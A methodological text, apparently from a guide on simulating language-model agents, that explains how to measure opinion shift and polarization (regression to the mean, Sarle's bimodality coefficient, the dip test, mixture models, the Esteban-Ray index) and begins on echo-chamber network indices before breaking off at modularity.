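A rating that is unusually high partly by chance will probably be lower the next time. This regression to the mean biases G downward. Suppose an agent is truly neutral but its ratings have noise of 0.12. If the first rating is positive, it will be about 0.10 on average, and the second will average zero, so the agent seems to have moderated by 0.10 when it hasn't changed. Averaging over ten such agents reduces the bias to about 0.03, which is still enough to hide a small effect in groups that start near neutral.

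Regression to the mean can also look like persuasion. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, repeated a conformity test in which students rated faces twice, and found that the effect disappeared once they controlled for regression. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* explains how the problem arises in such experiments. Children could be shown a supposed group rating three or more points below their own only if their first rating was at least 4. High first ratings, which tend to fall anyway, therefore mostly received lower feedback. Similarly, an agent whose first answer in a discussion came out too high will usually see lower answers from the others, and its next answer will probably be lower even if it ignores them.

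Regression toward the mean doesn't explain all conformity. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, confirmed the distortion with a control group but still found an effect that only social influence could explain. Another common correction is to include the first rating in a regression analysis. This corrects too little if the first rating is noisy, as Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) acknowledge in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*. Researchers have a simpler remedy with agents. They can ask each agent twice before the discussion, in separate copies of the conversation, then use one answer to determine the group's leaning and the other as the baseline for the shift. The errors in the two answers are then independent, so the bias disappears.

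The ends of the scale also limit how far a group can move and how much its members can vary. A group at +0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but can fall by 1.9. Epstein (2025) criticises the usual statistical models of repeated surveys for assuming equal room in both directions. Noise adds to this asymmetry, because an agent whose typical answer is +1 can only err downward. Variance can never exceed 1 − m², where m is the group's mean, so the limit falls from 1 at a mean of zero to 0.19 at a mean of 0.9. LONE DISSENTER's variance of 0.36 is already the maximum its mean allows.

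Starting a group's mean opinion well inside the scale leaves it room to move. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* tried three sets of starting opinions and chose 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 because that set left the most room for the mean to move either way.

Researchers can also compare a topic that a group discussed with topics it did not discuss. Brauer and colleagues did this with 35 groups of four students, who rated ten political issues before and after a series of one-minute conversations. The final ratings used a 29-point scale, so a rating could be at most 14 points from the midpoint. After adjustment for the initial ratings, the average distance from the midpoint was 5.81 on discussed issues and 4.84 on the others. The analysis treated each group as one observation because members who have talked to one another are not independent. For the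 same reason, five runs with ten agents each provide five observations of G, not fifty.

Even a reliable shift may not come from listening to others. In the same experiment, students became more extreme the more often they stated their own opinion, while the number of times they heard someone else speak had no reliable effect. Hearing from more different people seemed to matter, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Agents that write a statement every round also restate their views repeatedly, so a positive G alone does not show that they persuaded one another.

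## Testing for two camps with bimodality statistics

Two opposing camps and an even spread of opinions can have the same variance. Bimodality statistics are meant to distinguish them by measuring the shape of the distribution, regardless of its width. Simulation researchers often use Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which combines two measures of shape, skewness and kurtosis.

### Sarle's coefficient

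Both measures use standardised opinions, zᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/s, which give each agent's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Skewness, γ, is the average cube of these distances, and kurtosis, κ, is the average fourth power:

γ = (1/N) × Σ zᵢ³ and κ = (1/N) × Σ zᵢ⁴

Skewness is zero in a symmetrical population and negative when a few agents lie far below the rest. Kurtosis is high when most agents are close to the mean and a few are far from it. It reaches its minimum of 1 when every agent is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, as in EQUAL CAMPS. The population form of Sarle's coefficient is

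b = (γ² + 1) ÷ κ

The squared skewness corrects for unequal camps. A small camp lies many standard deviations from the mean, which raises both the kurtosis κ and the squared skewness γ². If a share p of the agents hold one opinion and the rest hold another, then γ² = 1/[p(1 − p)] − 4 and κ = 1/[p(1 − p)] − 3, so γ² + 1 = κ and b is 1 for any p. In any population, b can't exceed 1. The standardized opinion z has variance 1, z² has variance κ − 1, and their covariance is γ. A squared covariance never exceeds the product of the variances, so γ² + 1 can't exceed κ.

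In LONE DISSENTER, nine agents are a third of a standard deviation above the mean and one is three standard deviations below it. That gives γ = (9/27 − 27)/10 = −2.67 and κ = (9/81 + 81)/10 = 8.11, so b = (7.11 + 1)/8.11 = 1, the same as for EQUAL CAMPS.

Researchers usually call a population bimodal if its bimodality coefficient b is above 5/9, or about 0.556. A continuous uniform distribution has this value, and because it is flat, it is a natural borderline between one peak and two. For opinions spread uniformly from −1 to +1, the average square is 1/3 and the average fourth power is 1/5, so the kurtosis is (1/5)/(1/3)² = 9/5 and b is 5/9. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a b of 1/3.

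Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, trace the coefficient to a 1990 manual for the statistics program SAS, which listed it under "Miscellaneous Formulas". The manual's version corrects for small samples:

b = (g² + 1) ÷ [k + 3(N − 1)²/((N − 2)(N − 3))]

g = γ × √[N(N − 1)]/(N − 2)

k = (N − 1)/[(N − 2)(N − 3)] × [(N + 1)(κ − 3) + 6]

Here g is the corrected skewness and k is the corrected excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3). For EQUAL CAMPS, g is 0, k is 9/56 × (−22 + 6) = −2.57, and the last term in the denominator is 243/56 = 4.34. The result is 1/1.77, or 0.57.

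| Population | Skewness γ | Kurtosis κ | b, population form | b, small-sample form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN SPREAD | 0 | 1.7 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| EQUAL CAMPS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| LONE DISSENTER | −2.67 | 8.11 | 1 | 0.77 |
| SMALL GAP | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| EXTREME AGREEMENT | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

### False alarms and missed camps

With ten agents, the small-sample form gives a lone dissenter a much higher score than two equal camps, which barely pass the cut-off. With eight agents, two equal camps score only 0.48 and fail. A little variation within the camps also brings the score below the cut-off. If five agents are at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and another five are at the corresponding negative values, the score is 0.51, even though every agent is at least 0.6 from neutral.

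Skewed populations cause the opposite error. Pfister and colleagues constructed a skewed set of 100 values with one obvious peak, and it scored higher than a similar set with two peaks. Agents often produce this shape when they crowd toward one end of a scale. If seven agents are at +1, two at +0.5 and one at 0, the small-sample score is 0.59, which is higher than the score for EQUAL CAMPS.

The population form also puts EVEN SPREAD above the cut-off of 5/9, because the cut-off assumes a continuous scale. When agents divide equally among a limited number of evenly spaced options, the coefficient is always above the cut-off. It is 0.59 with five options and 0.57 with seven. The small-sample form avoids this error with ten agents, but with 500 agents it gives 0.58 for an even spread over five options.

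The choice between the two forms is unimportant in large populations. Oliveira, de Arruda and Moreno (2024), in *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization*, applied the small-sample form and the 5/9 cut-off to rule-based simulations with 1,000 agents. After they fitted the simulation to Twitter data, the average coefficient was 0.89 for the Brexit debate and 0.62 for a debate about vaccines, and they concluded that opinion was polarized in both. The vaccine value alone would be weak evidence of polarization, since a skewed population with one peak can easily reach 0.62.

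In small populations, a study has to state exactly which formula it used. *Fast nonlinear integration drives accurate encoding of input information* combines the small-sample denominator with uncorrected skewness and kurtosis. This mix makes little difference with thousands of samples, but it would lower the bimodality coefficient of EQUAL CAMPS from 0.57 to 0.43.

At full consensus, the standard deviation is zero, so the bimodality coefficient is undefined. Software may then drop the run from an average without warning. If four of five runs end in consensus and one ends in two camps, dropping the four leaves an average of 1, the maximum, when the population form of the coefficient is used.

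### Why the coefficient ignores the size of a disagreement

SMALL GAP and EQUAL CAMPS have the same score because standardising removes the width of the distribution. In *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, Musco and colleagues treat this as an advantage. They call a measure "group-based" if it stays the same when every opinion moves by the same amount, changes sign, or is multiplied by the same number. Variance fails the last condition, scale invariance.

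Their argument concerns the DeGroot model, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. If W is the table of weights, then x(t + 1) = W x(t). In a connected network, opinions normally converge to a single value and the variance goes to zero. The theorem describes the shape of the disagreement that remains as it shrinks:

[x(t) − m(t)] ÷ ‖x(t) − m(t)‖ → ± [v₂ − mean(v₂)] ÷ ‖v₂ − mean(v₂)‖

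The double bars denote the length of a vector, and v₂ is the second eigenvector of W. An eigenvector is a pattern of opinions that averaging only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector is complete agreement, which averaging doesn't change. The second is the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly, so it eventually outlasts the others. Therefore f(x(t)) → f(v₂) for any continuous group-based measure f. The limit depends on the network and not on the agents' starting opinions. The theorem requires ties that run in both directions, starting opinions that contain some of the second pattern, and second and third eigenvalues of different sizes.

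For example, suppose each agent in EQUAL CAMPS gives a total weight of 0.75 to its own camp, itself included, and 0.25 to the other. The distance between the camps then halves every round, falling from 2 to less than 0.02 after seven rounds, while the coefficient stays at 1.

Musco and colleagues also simulated the model on a network of 1,000 people in five communities. The coefficient started at about 1/3, with random opinions, and settled at 0.658. On 100 Facebook networks from American colleges, the coefficient rose in all but five, and the median limit was 0.917. They count any value above the normal distribution's 1/3 as polarized. This standard is much looser than 5/9, and opinions spread evenly across the range would meet it.

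Variance tends to fall in the DeGroot model, so modellers who want to reproduce growing polarization often choose a more complicated model. Musco and colleagues propose changing the measure instead. They cite research suggesting that people's sense of polarization depends more on visible groups than on the absolute distance between opinions, but they leave that psychological question to others.

The argument has a practical weakness for language-model agents, because the theorem concerns exact numbers that can keep shrinking forever, while an agent's ratings are noisy and move in steps. Once the real differences are smaller than the noise, the coefficient measures the noise. Suppose nine agents score 0.50 on the questionnaire of Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues and one scores 0.56, a difference of one point on one item. The population form of the coefficient is then 1, the maximum. If that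 agent changes that one answer to match the others, the coefficient is undefined. Scale invariance is therefore useful for finding the structure of a disagreement only after another measure has shown that the disagreement is worth describing.

### Hartigan's dip test

The coefficient has no known distribution under the hypothesis of a single peak, so it does not provide a significance test. Pfister and colleagues recommend using it alongside the dip test, which does. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, define the dip as the largest difference between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with one peak. The calculation has four steps:

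1. Sort the opinions and plot the cumulative share, meaning the share of agents at or below each point on the scale.
2. Find the one-peaked distribution whose cumulative curve stays closest to this plot. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it.
3. Record the largest vertical distance that remains. This is the dip.
4. Draw many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and calculate the dip of each. The p-value is the share of these samples with a dip at least as large as the observed one.

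The comparison uses the uniform distribution because it is the one-peaked distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. The test doesn't assume that camps have any particular shape. A significant result means there is more than one peak, which could be two camps or more.

Except at full consensus, the dip lies between 1/(2N) and 1/4. Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* notes that two groups of equal size reach the maximum when all agents within each group hold the same opinion. LONE DISSENTER has the minimum for ten agents, 0.05, so the dip test correctly shows no sign of two peaks. The test doesn't help with SMALL GAP, whose dip is 0.25, because it ignores scale, as the coefficient does.

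The next table repeats the proportions of EQUAL CAMPS and EVEN SPREAD in larger populations. MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015) gives the formula used for the significance thresholds, (0.5459 − 0.3381/√N)/√N. The formula was fitted to samples of 500 or more, so the threshold for ten agents is only approximate.

| Quantity | 10 agents | 50 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-sample coefficient, two equal camps | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
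| Small-sample coefficient, even spread over five options | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Dip, two equal camps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dip, even spread over five options | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Dip needed for p < 0.05 | about 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.024 |

With ten agents, the test detects only very clear camps. It detects the earlier example with opinions from 0.6 to 1 on each side, which has a dip of about 0.19 and which the coefficient missed. Overlapping camps can go undetected even in larger populations. Maechler and Ringach (2025), in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, give an example with two groups of 50 whose averages are three standard deviations apart, and note that the result is usually not significant.

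Coarse scales are a more serious problem, because the thresholds assume that no two agents give the same answer. MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) proves that the dip is always at least half the share of the second most common answer. Suppose 50 agents answer on a five-point scale, with 5, 10, 20, 10 and 5 agents choosing the successive options. The only peak is in the middle, but the second most common answer has a 20% share, so the dip is at least 0.10 and the test rejects a single peak. With 500 agents, a share of about 5% or more is enough for the test to reject. Researchers can correct for this by rounding the simulated samples in step 4 to the agents' answer options.

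### Ashman's D

Ashman's D, which has nothing to do with the mean displacement D, measures how far apart two camps are relative to their internal variety. If the camps have means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

Ashman's D = √2 × |μ₁ − μ₂| ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

When both camps have the same standard deviation, Ashman's D is the distance between their means divided by that standard deviation. The measure assumes that each camp is roughly normal, and a clean separation usually requires a value above 2. In the example with opinions from 0.6 to 1 on each side, the means are 1.6 apart and each camp has a standard deviation of 0.14, so D is 11.3.

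To calculate Ashman's D, researchers need to know which agent belongs to which camp. It is a mistake to split the population at its mean and compare the halves, because the split itself creates a separation. A normal distribution split this way gives a D of 2.6, and a uniform one gives 3.5. Both values exceed the threshold of 2, although neither distribution contains two camps. Researchers should instead assign agents to camps using something other than their final opinions, such as the personas they received at the start, or using a fitted mixture model.

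Even with known camps, ten agents provide only a rough estimate. If each camp has five members and the same true standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from about a third below the estimate to almost twice it. With 50 agents the interval runs from 17% below to 25% above, and with 500 it is about 6% either way. On a coarse scale, all members of a camp may choose the same option, which makes the camp's standard deviation zero. If this happens in both camps, Ashman's D is infinite, however close the two options are. The formula also does not include camp size.

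### Mixture models

A mixture model treats the population as a blend of normal distributions and estimates them from the data. The researcher fits one normal distribution, which has two parameters, and then a blend of two, which has five: two means, two standard deviations and the share of agents in the first camp. The blend always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, is

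AIC = 2 × (number of parameters) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the observed opinions. The model with the lower AIC is preferred, so the blend is chosen only if the logarithm of its likelihood is more than 3 higher than the other model's.

Using AIC to choose between one group and two can find camps that overlap too much for the dip test, but it gives many false alarms. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compared this method with the bimodality coefficient and the dip test on 17,600 simulated samples, each with 250 to 2,000 values and many of them skewed. Among samples with only one group, AIC wrongly selected two groups 81% of the time. The coefficient gave a false alarm in 14% or 21% of these samples (the paper's table and text differ), and the dip test in none.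 When samples did contain two groups, AIC detected them about 95% of the time, compared with roughly 60–65% for the other two methods.

One reason for the false alarms is that the test detects departures from normality. If a population has one peak but a long tail, two normal distributions fit it better than one, even though there are no camps. Two camps can also produce a single peak. A mixture of two equally large normal groups with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The choice of method also matters a great deal in real data. In *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and ‘Free Choice’ Saccades*, a study of eye movements, AIC classified 117 of 180 distributions as bimodal, while the bimodality coefficient exceeded 5/9 in only 45.

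Ten agents are too few for a model with five parameters. Fifty are enough to estimate well-separated camps of similar size, but a camp with 10% of the agents would still have only five members. With 500 agents the estimates are much more stable, but the evidence against a perfect normal curve also accumulates while AIC's penalty stays the same. Even a slight skew can then lead AIC to favor a second "camp". Coarse scales can make the method fail with any number of agents. If several agents give the same answer, the model can center one camp exactly on that answer and shrink its standard deviation toward zero, so the likelihood grows without limit. Researchers should prevent this by setting a minimum standard deviation, and the noise in a single agent's rating is a sensible choice.

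### What to report beside a bimodality score

All these methods treat opinions as independent draws from one distribution. Agents in the same run influence one another, so a small p-value describes the shape of the final opinions but not what produced it. Pooling runs is worse because it can create two camps when no population divided. If five runs of ten agents each reach consensus, some at +0.8 and others at −0.8, the 50 pooled opinions form two perfect camps. Researchers should therefore calculate the statistics separately for each run.

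A study that reports a bimodality score should also report the number of agents in each camp, the gap between the camps' average opinions, and the standard deviation of the whole population. LONE DISSENTER has camps of 9 and 1, a gap of 2, and a standard deviation of 0.6. SMALL GAP has camps of 5 and 5, a gap of 0.02, and a standard deviation of 0.01. Both have a perfect score in the population form, but the extra numbers show that the first has a single outlier and the second has almost no disagreement. These separate figures are still needed with the Esteban-Ray index, which combines camp size and distance in one value.

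A workable rule is to claim a split only if the smaller camp has a minimum share of the agents, such as 20%, and the gap between the camps is clearly larger than both the noise in a rating and one step of the scale. Researchers should choose these limits, and the method of assigning agents to camps, before they see the results. If a run fails either condition, they should still report its bimodality score, but not as evidence of polarization.

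## Computing the Esteban-Ray index

The Esteban-Ray index combines the sizes of the camps and the distances between them in one number. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed it for incomes in *On the Measurement of Polarization* (1994). Other researchers have since used it to measure political and religious divisions and the polarization of simulated opinions.

### Identification and alienation

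Esteban and Ray begin with the antagonism one person feels toward another. They assume it grows with alienation, the distance between the two people's positions, and with identification, which depends on how many others share the first person's position. A lone extremist may be far from everyone else but has no group to act with. Duclos, Esteban and Ray (2004) explain in *Polarization* that the aim is to find correlates of organised unrest, such as strikes and demonstrations, which requires group identity as well as differences.

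Suppose group i holds position yᵢ and contains a share pᵢ of the population. Each of its members feels antagonism pᵢ^α × |yᵢ − yⱼ| toward each member of group j. Adding this up over all pairs of people gives

ER = K × Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1+α) pⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|

The exponent α sets how strongly group size matters, and the constant K sets the units. In LONE DISSENTER, with α = 1 and K = 1, the nine agents contribute 0.9² × 0.1 × 2 = 0.162 and the dissenter contributes 0.1² × 0.9 × 2 = 0.018, so the index is 0.18.

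| Population | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN SPREAD | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| EQUAL CAMPS | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| LONE DISSENTER | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SMALL GAP | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| EXTREME AGREEMENT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, EQUAL CAMPS scores about three times as high as EVEN SPREAD and a hundred times as high as SMALL GAP. The bimodality coefficient does not distinguish EQUAL CAMPS from SMALL GAP. At α = 0, group size has no extra effect, and the index is the expected distance between two randomly selected individuals, as the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) notes. It is slightly smaller than the mean pairwise distance P because the random draw can pick the same agent twice.

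The choice of α can reverse a ranking. EVEN SPREAD scores higher than LONE DISSENTER at α = 0.5 but lower at α = 1, and the order changes at about α = 0.91. Researchers should therefore choose α before they see the results and report at least one other value. They should not compare scores computed with different exponents, because the index's range shrinks as α rises. For opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, the maximum is 2^(−α), the score of EQUAL CAMPS. Setting K to 2^α makes the index run from 0 to 1.

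### The axioms and the range of α

Esteban and Ray derived the formula from a basic condition and three axioms. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, restate them as follows:

- **Condition H:** If one population is more polarized than another, it stays so when both grow by the same factor.
- **Axiom 1:** Take one large group and two small, equal groups that are close to each other. Merging the small groups at their midpoint raises polarization.
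- **Axiom 2:** Take two unequal groups at the ends and a third group between them, closer to the smaller one. Moving the third group even closer to the smaller one raises polarization.
- **Axiom 3:** Take two equal groups at the ends and a third group exactly halfway between them. Moving people from the middle to the ends, in equal numbers, raises polarization.

Together the axioms allow any α above 0 and up to about 1.6. Axiom 1 rules out 0 because merging two small groups has to raise the index. Axiom 3 sets the upper limit. When α is too high, the index gives so much weight to the largest group that moving agents from a large centre to the extremes lowers the score. Suppose eight of ten agents are at 0, with one at each extreme. If two of the eight move to each extreme, the index rises from 0.148 to 0.276 at α = 1 but falls from 0.107 to 0.103 at α = 1.9. *A Formal Model for Polarization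 under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) gives the range as 0 to 2, which is too wide, although its simulations use 1.6.

### When every agent counts as its own group

The commonest way to get the index wrong is to sum over agents instead of groups. With n agents, each then has a share of 1/n, so the identification term is the same for everyone and comes out of the sum:

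ER = K × n^(−α) × (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

This is just the average distance between agents divided by n^α, so it no longer measures whether agents cluster. At α = 1 with ten agents, EQUAL CAMPS scores 0.1 and EVEN SPREAD 0.08, so the ratio between them falls from about 3 to 1.25. The score also depends on population size. A hundred agents in two equal camps would score 0.01, a tenth of the score for ten agents.

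*Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025) gives a formula for its simulations that sums |oᵢ − oⱼ| ÷ n^(2+α) over all pairs of agents, where o is an agent's opinion and n is the population size, with α = 1.6 and K = 1. For the paper's 50 agents, the maximum is about 0.0019, whereas the index over groups would have a maximum of 0.33.

Donkers and Ziegler consider the index suitable because some of their populations end in three camps. But with the printed formula, three equal camps at −1, 0 and +1 would score 89% as high as EQUAL CAMPS, compared with 46% when the index is computed over groups. Every run has 50 agents, so comparing scores across runs is still a valid way to compare average distance. The scores are evidence about clustering only if the software groups the agents in a step that the formula omits.

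Correct code can produce the same error if it groups agents only when their opinions are identical, because small differences then break up a camp. If the agents in EQUAL CAMPS all differ by a few thousandths, they form ten groups instead of two, and the index drops from 0.5 to about 0.1. Duclos and colleagues call this discontinuity a conceptual drawback of the 1994 index, which assumes that the population has already gathered into groups. Language-model agents seldom meet that condition when researchers score them on several questions, because noise alone separates agents with the same typical answer.

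Two tests catch most of these mistakes. The code should return 0.5 for EQUAL CAMPS at α = 1 whether there are ten agents or a hundred, and the score should barely change when the researcher adds a small random number to each opinion.

### Sorting opinions into bins

The simplest remedy is to divide the opinion scale into bins and treat the agents in each bin as one group. Alvim and colleagues use five equal bins, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", and place each group at the midpoint of its bin. The index is then zero exactly when all agents fall into the same bin.

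Results can depend heavily on where the bins begin and end. The next table uses α = 1 and bin midpoints, with opinions on a boundary assigned to the higher bin.

| Population | Exact opinions | Five bins | Four bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN SPREAD | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.176 |
| EQUAL CAMPS | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| LONE DISSENTER | 0.18 | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| SMALL GAP | 0.005 | 0 | 0.125 |
| EXTREME AGREEMENT | 0 | 0 | 0 |

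With five bins, all ten agents in SMALL GAP are in the bin from 0.2 to 0.6. With four bins, a boundary at 0.5 splits them into two groups, and the 0.02 difference between the groups becomes 0.5, the distance between the bins' midpoints. LONE DISSENTER scores higher than EVEN SPREAD with five bins but lower with four, because using four bins puts the agents at 0.5 and +1 into one large group.

Using the average opinion in each bin instead of the midpoint removes part of the problem. SMALL GAP then scores 0.005 with four bins, and EQUAL CAMPS scores 0.5 with either number of bins. But the bin boundaries still determine the group sizes. Researchers should make the bins several times wider than the noise in a single rating, then repeat the calculation with a different number of bins and with shifted boundaries. If the ranking of two conditions changes, the index doesn't support a claim about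 which is more polarized.

Binned scores are also hard to compare across papers. Alvim and colleagues use opinions from 0 to 1 and set K to 1,000. Their maximum score is about 132, because the midpoints of the outer bins are only 0.8 apart and α is 1.6, so a score of 100 would be about three quarters of the maximum.

### The continuous version

Duclos and colleagues avoid bins by replacing the size of a person's group with the density of the population around that person's position:

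P(α) = ∫∫ f(x)^(1+α) f(y) |y − x| dy dx

Here f is the density of opinions, which is high where many agents hold similar views. The axioms are new but resemble those of the 1994 version. Squeezing a single one-peaked group toward its centre must not raise polarization. With three separate groups, squeezing the two outer ones, each toward its own centre, must not lower it. With four groups, moving the two middle ones outward must raise it. The last axiom is Condition H again. The first axiom requires α to be at most 1 and the second requires it to be at least 0.25, so the permitted range is narrower than in 1994.

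To estimate the index from a list of opinions:

1. Calculate each agent's average distance from all agents, itself included.
2. Estimate the density at each agent's position by placing a small bell curve over every opinion and averaging the heights of the curves at that position. The width of the curves is called the bandwidth.
3. Raise each density to the power α and multiply it by the distance from step 1.
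4. Average the results.

The choice of bandwidth affects the score, as bin width did. Duclos and colleagues give a rule of thumb, 4.7 × s × α^0.1 ÷ √n, where s is the standard deviation. They applied their method to household incomes in 21 countries, with about 1,800 to 66,000 observations per survey. EQUAL CAMPS has only ten agents, so the rule gives a bandwidth of 1.49 on a scale that is 2 wide, which blurs the two camps together. At α = 1, EQUAL CAMPS then scores 0.19, less than EVEN SPREAD at 0.21. With a bandwidth of 0.2 for both populations, the scores are 1.00 and 0.34, close to the expected ratio of 3. For small populations, researchers should set one bandwidth in advance, based on the noise in the ratings, and use it for every run.

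At α = 1, squeezing the whole distribution leaves the continuous index unchanged, so the index misses this change just as the bimodality coefficient does. Duclos and colleagues do not think a good measure must have this invariance and prefer to consider a range of exponents. At α = 0.5, halving every distance multiplies the index by 0.71. A fixed bandwidth also helps, because once the camps are closer than the bandwidth, the estimate merges them into one group.

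The exponent also changed the results for real data. In surveys from around 1990, the Czech Republic had the lowest income inequality of the 21 countries, but its polarization at α = 1 was the eleventh lowest. The United States had the third-highest inequality and the ninth-lowest polarization.

### The revision by Crespo and Raventós-Pujol

The 1994 proof treats people as infinitely divisible, so a group can be smaller than one person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol drop this assumption and require every group to contain a whole number of individuals. The original axioms then permit a wider family of indices, in which the antagonism of one person toward another is

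pᵢ^α × f(|yᵢ − yⱼ|)

The function f must be zero at zero distance, never decrease, and be convex, meaning that each further step of distance adds at least as much as the one before. The 1994 index is the special case where f is the distance itself. Squared distance and many other functions also meet these conditions. Any α up to about 1.6 works with every such function, and with squared distance α can be as high as about 1.9.

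Their proof also shows what each axiom does. Condition H forces antagonism to be the product of a power α of group size and a function f of distance. Axiom 1 requires α to be above zero, and Axiom 2 requires f to be convex. Axiom 3 limits which exponents can go with which functions. A researcher who thinks that antagonism stops growing beyond some distance can therefore drop only Axiom 2.

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that the 1994 index sometimes ranks populations in the wrong order. In one example, three groups of equal size sit at the two ends and in the middle. The members of the middle group then move very close to the ends. Most people would say the population has become more polarized, since the centre is now empty, but the index falls for any α of 0.3 or more.

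In an example with twelve agents, four start at −1, four at 0 and four at +1. Two of the middle agents then move to −0.9 and the other two to +0.9. At α = 1, the index drops from 0.296 to 0.276. The average distance between agents has grown, but the middle group of four has split into two groups of two, and the index treats agents at −0.9 and −1 as separate groups. With squared distance, the score rises from 0.44 to 0.53 because the larger distances outweigh the loss of identification.

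Binning also fixes the problem in this example. If the agents at −1 and −0.9 share one bin and those at 0.9 and +1 share another, the population has two camps of six and scores 0.48 when each camp is placed at its average position. This is the more useful fix for language-model agents, since a difference of 0.1 is within the noise of a typical rating. Squaring the distances alone would not fix an index that counts every agent as its own group, because the result would be twice the variance divided by n^α, which still measures dispersion.

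### When the index is worth using

The main argument for a combined index is that variance can fall while camps become more distinct. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) makes this objection to variance and also finds that Sarle's coefficient fails some of the paper's requirements for a polarization measure. Suppose all the agents in the earlier example, with opinions from 0.6 to 1 on each side, move to the centres of their camps at 0.8 and −0.8. Variance falls from 0.66 to 0.64, while the continuous index, with α = 1 and a bandwidth of 0.2, rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

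Expert judgement also offers some support for the index. Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, used a benchmark in which sixty polarization researchers rated fifteen invented opinion distributions. With the settings that best fit these distributions, the Esteban-Ray index put about 19 out of 20 pairs in the same order as the experts, though agreement may be lower on other distributions. It did better than two measures based on dispersion and as well as the new measure that Aranda and colleagues propose, the minimum effort needed to bring everyone to one position. The benchmark only compares single numbers, so it doesn't test whether the index is better than variance and a camp test reported side by side.

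*Opinion dynamics* suggests that no single number is likely to suit every purpose, and it concentrates on bimodality and dispersion. That is the better choice for most studies of language-model agents, because a single index hides the reason for a score. For example, at α = 1, two equal camps at −0.36 and +0.36 score 0.18, the same as LONE DISSENTER, although the first population has a moderate, even split and the second has a single extreme outlier.

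The index is most useful when many runs end with different numbers of camps and researchers need one value to rank the runs or to plot against a setting such as the number of committed agents. It also suits questions with a few ordered answers, where the answers define the groups. Researchers who use it should report α, K, the opinion scale and the rule for forming groups, along with the camp sizes and the gaps between camps.

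## Measuring echo chambers in the agents' network

To measure segregation, researchers need a record of the contacts between agents as well as the agents' opinions. The ten opinions in EQUAL CAMPS, for example, do not show whether the two camps talk to each other.

### Follows, exposure and replies

A simulated platform contains at least three networks. The follow network records who subscribes to whom, the exposure network records whose messages the software showed to whom, and the reply network records who answered or reposted whom. These networks can differ widely, since an agent may follow opponents whose posts never appear in its feed, or see opponents' posts every round and answer only its allies. A claim about an echo chamber should therefore say which network it describes.

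Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, measured the network that 500 agents formed by choosing whom to follow. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured replies and reposts among 100 agents on a fixed network. They also kept every agent's stance fixed, so any segregation in the replies came from whom the agents saw and chose to answer, not from persuasion.

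Reply networks are often very uneven. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) studies a social network for AI agents, where agents replied to 11.7 others on average but the median agent replied to only one. A few busy agents can therefore determine an index that counts every reply equally, so calculating the index for each agent and averaging the results is also worthwhile.

### Six indices

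**Opinion assortativity** is the correlation between the opinions at the two ends of a tie. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it so that 0 means random mixing and 1 means that every tie joins agents with identical opinions. For ties without a direction, it is

r = [(1/M) × Σ xᵢxⱼ − μ²] ÷ [(1/2M) × Σ kᵢxᵢ² − μ²]

Here M is the number of ties, kᵢ is the number of ties agent i has, and μ = (1/2M) × Σ kᵢxᵢ is the average opinion at the end of a tie. The first sum runs over ties and the others over agents. For comparison, the ages of married couples in a 1995 American survey had an assortativity of 0.57. Some papers use "assortativity" for a different quantity. The value of −0.21 in the Moltbook study, for example, is based on how many ties the connected agents have rather than on their opinions.

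**The E-I index** compares external ties, which join different camps, with internal ties:

E-I = (external − internal) ÷ (external + internal)

The E-I index runs from −1, when all ties are within camps, to +1, when all ties are between camps. Bin Tareaf reverses the sign and calls the result closure. If researchers assign agents to camps by the sign of their opinions, they also need a rule for agents whose opinion is exactly 0.

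**Modularity** compares the share of ties inside each camp with the share expected if ties formed at random between agents with the same numbers of ties:

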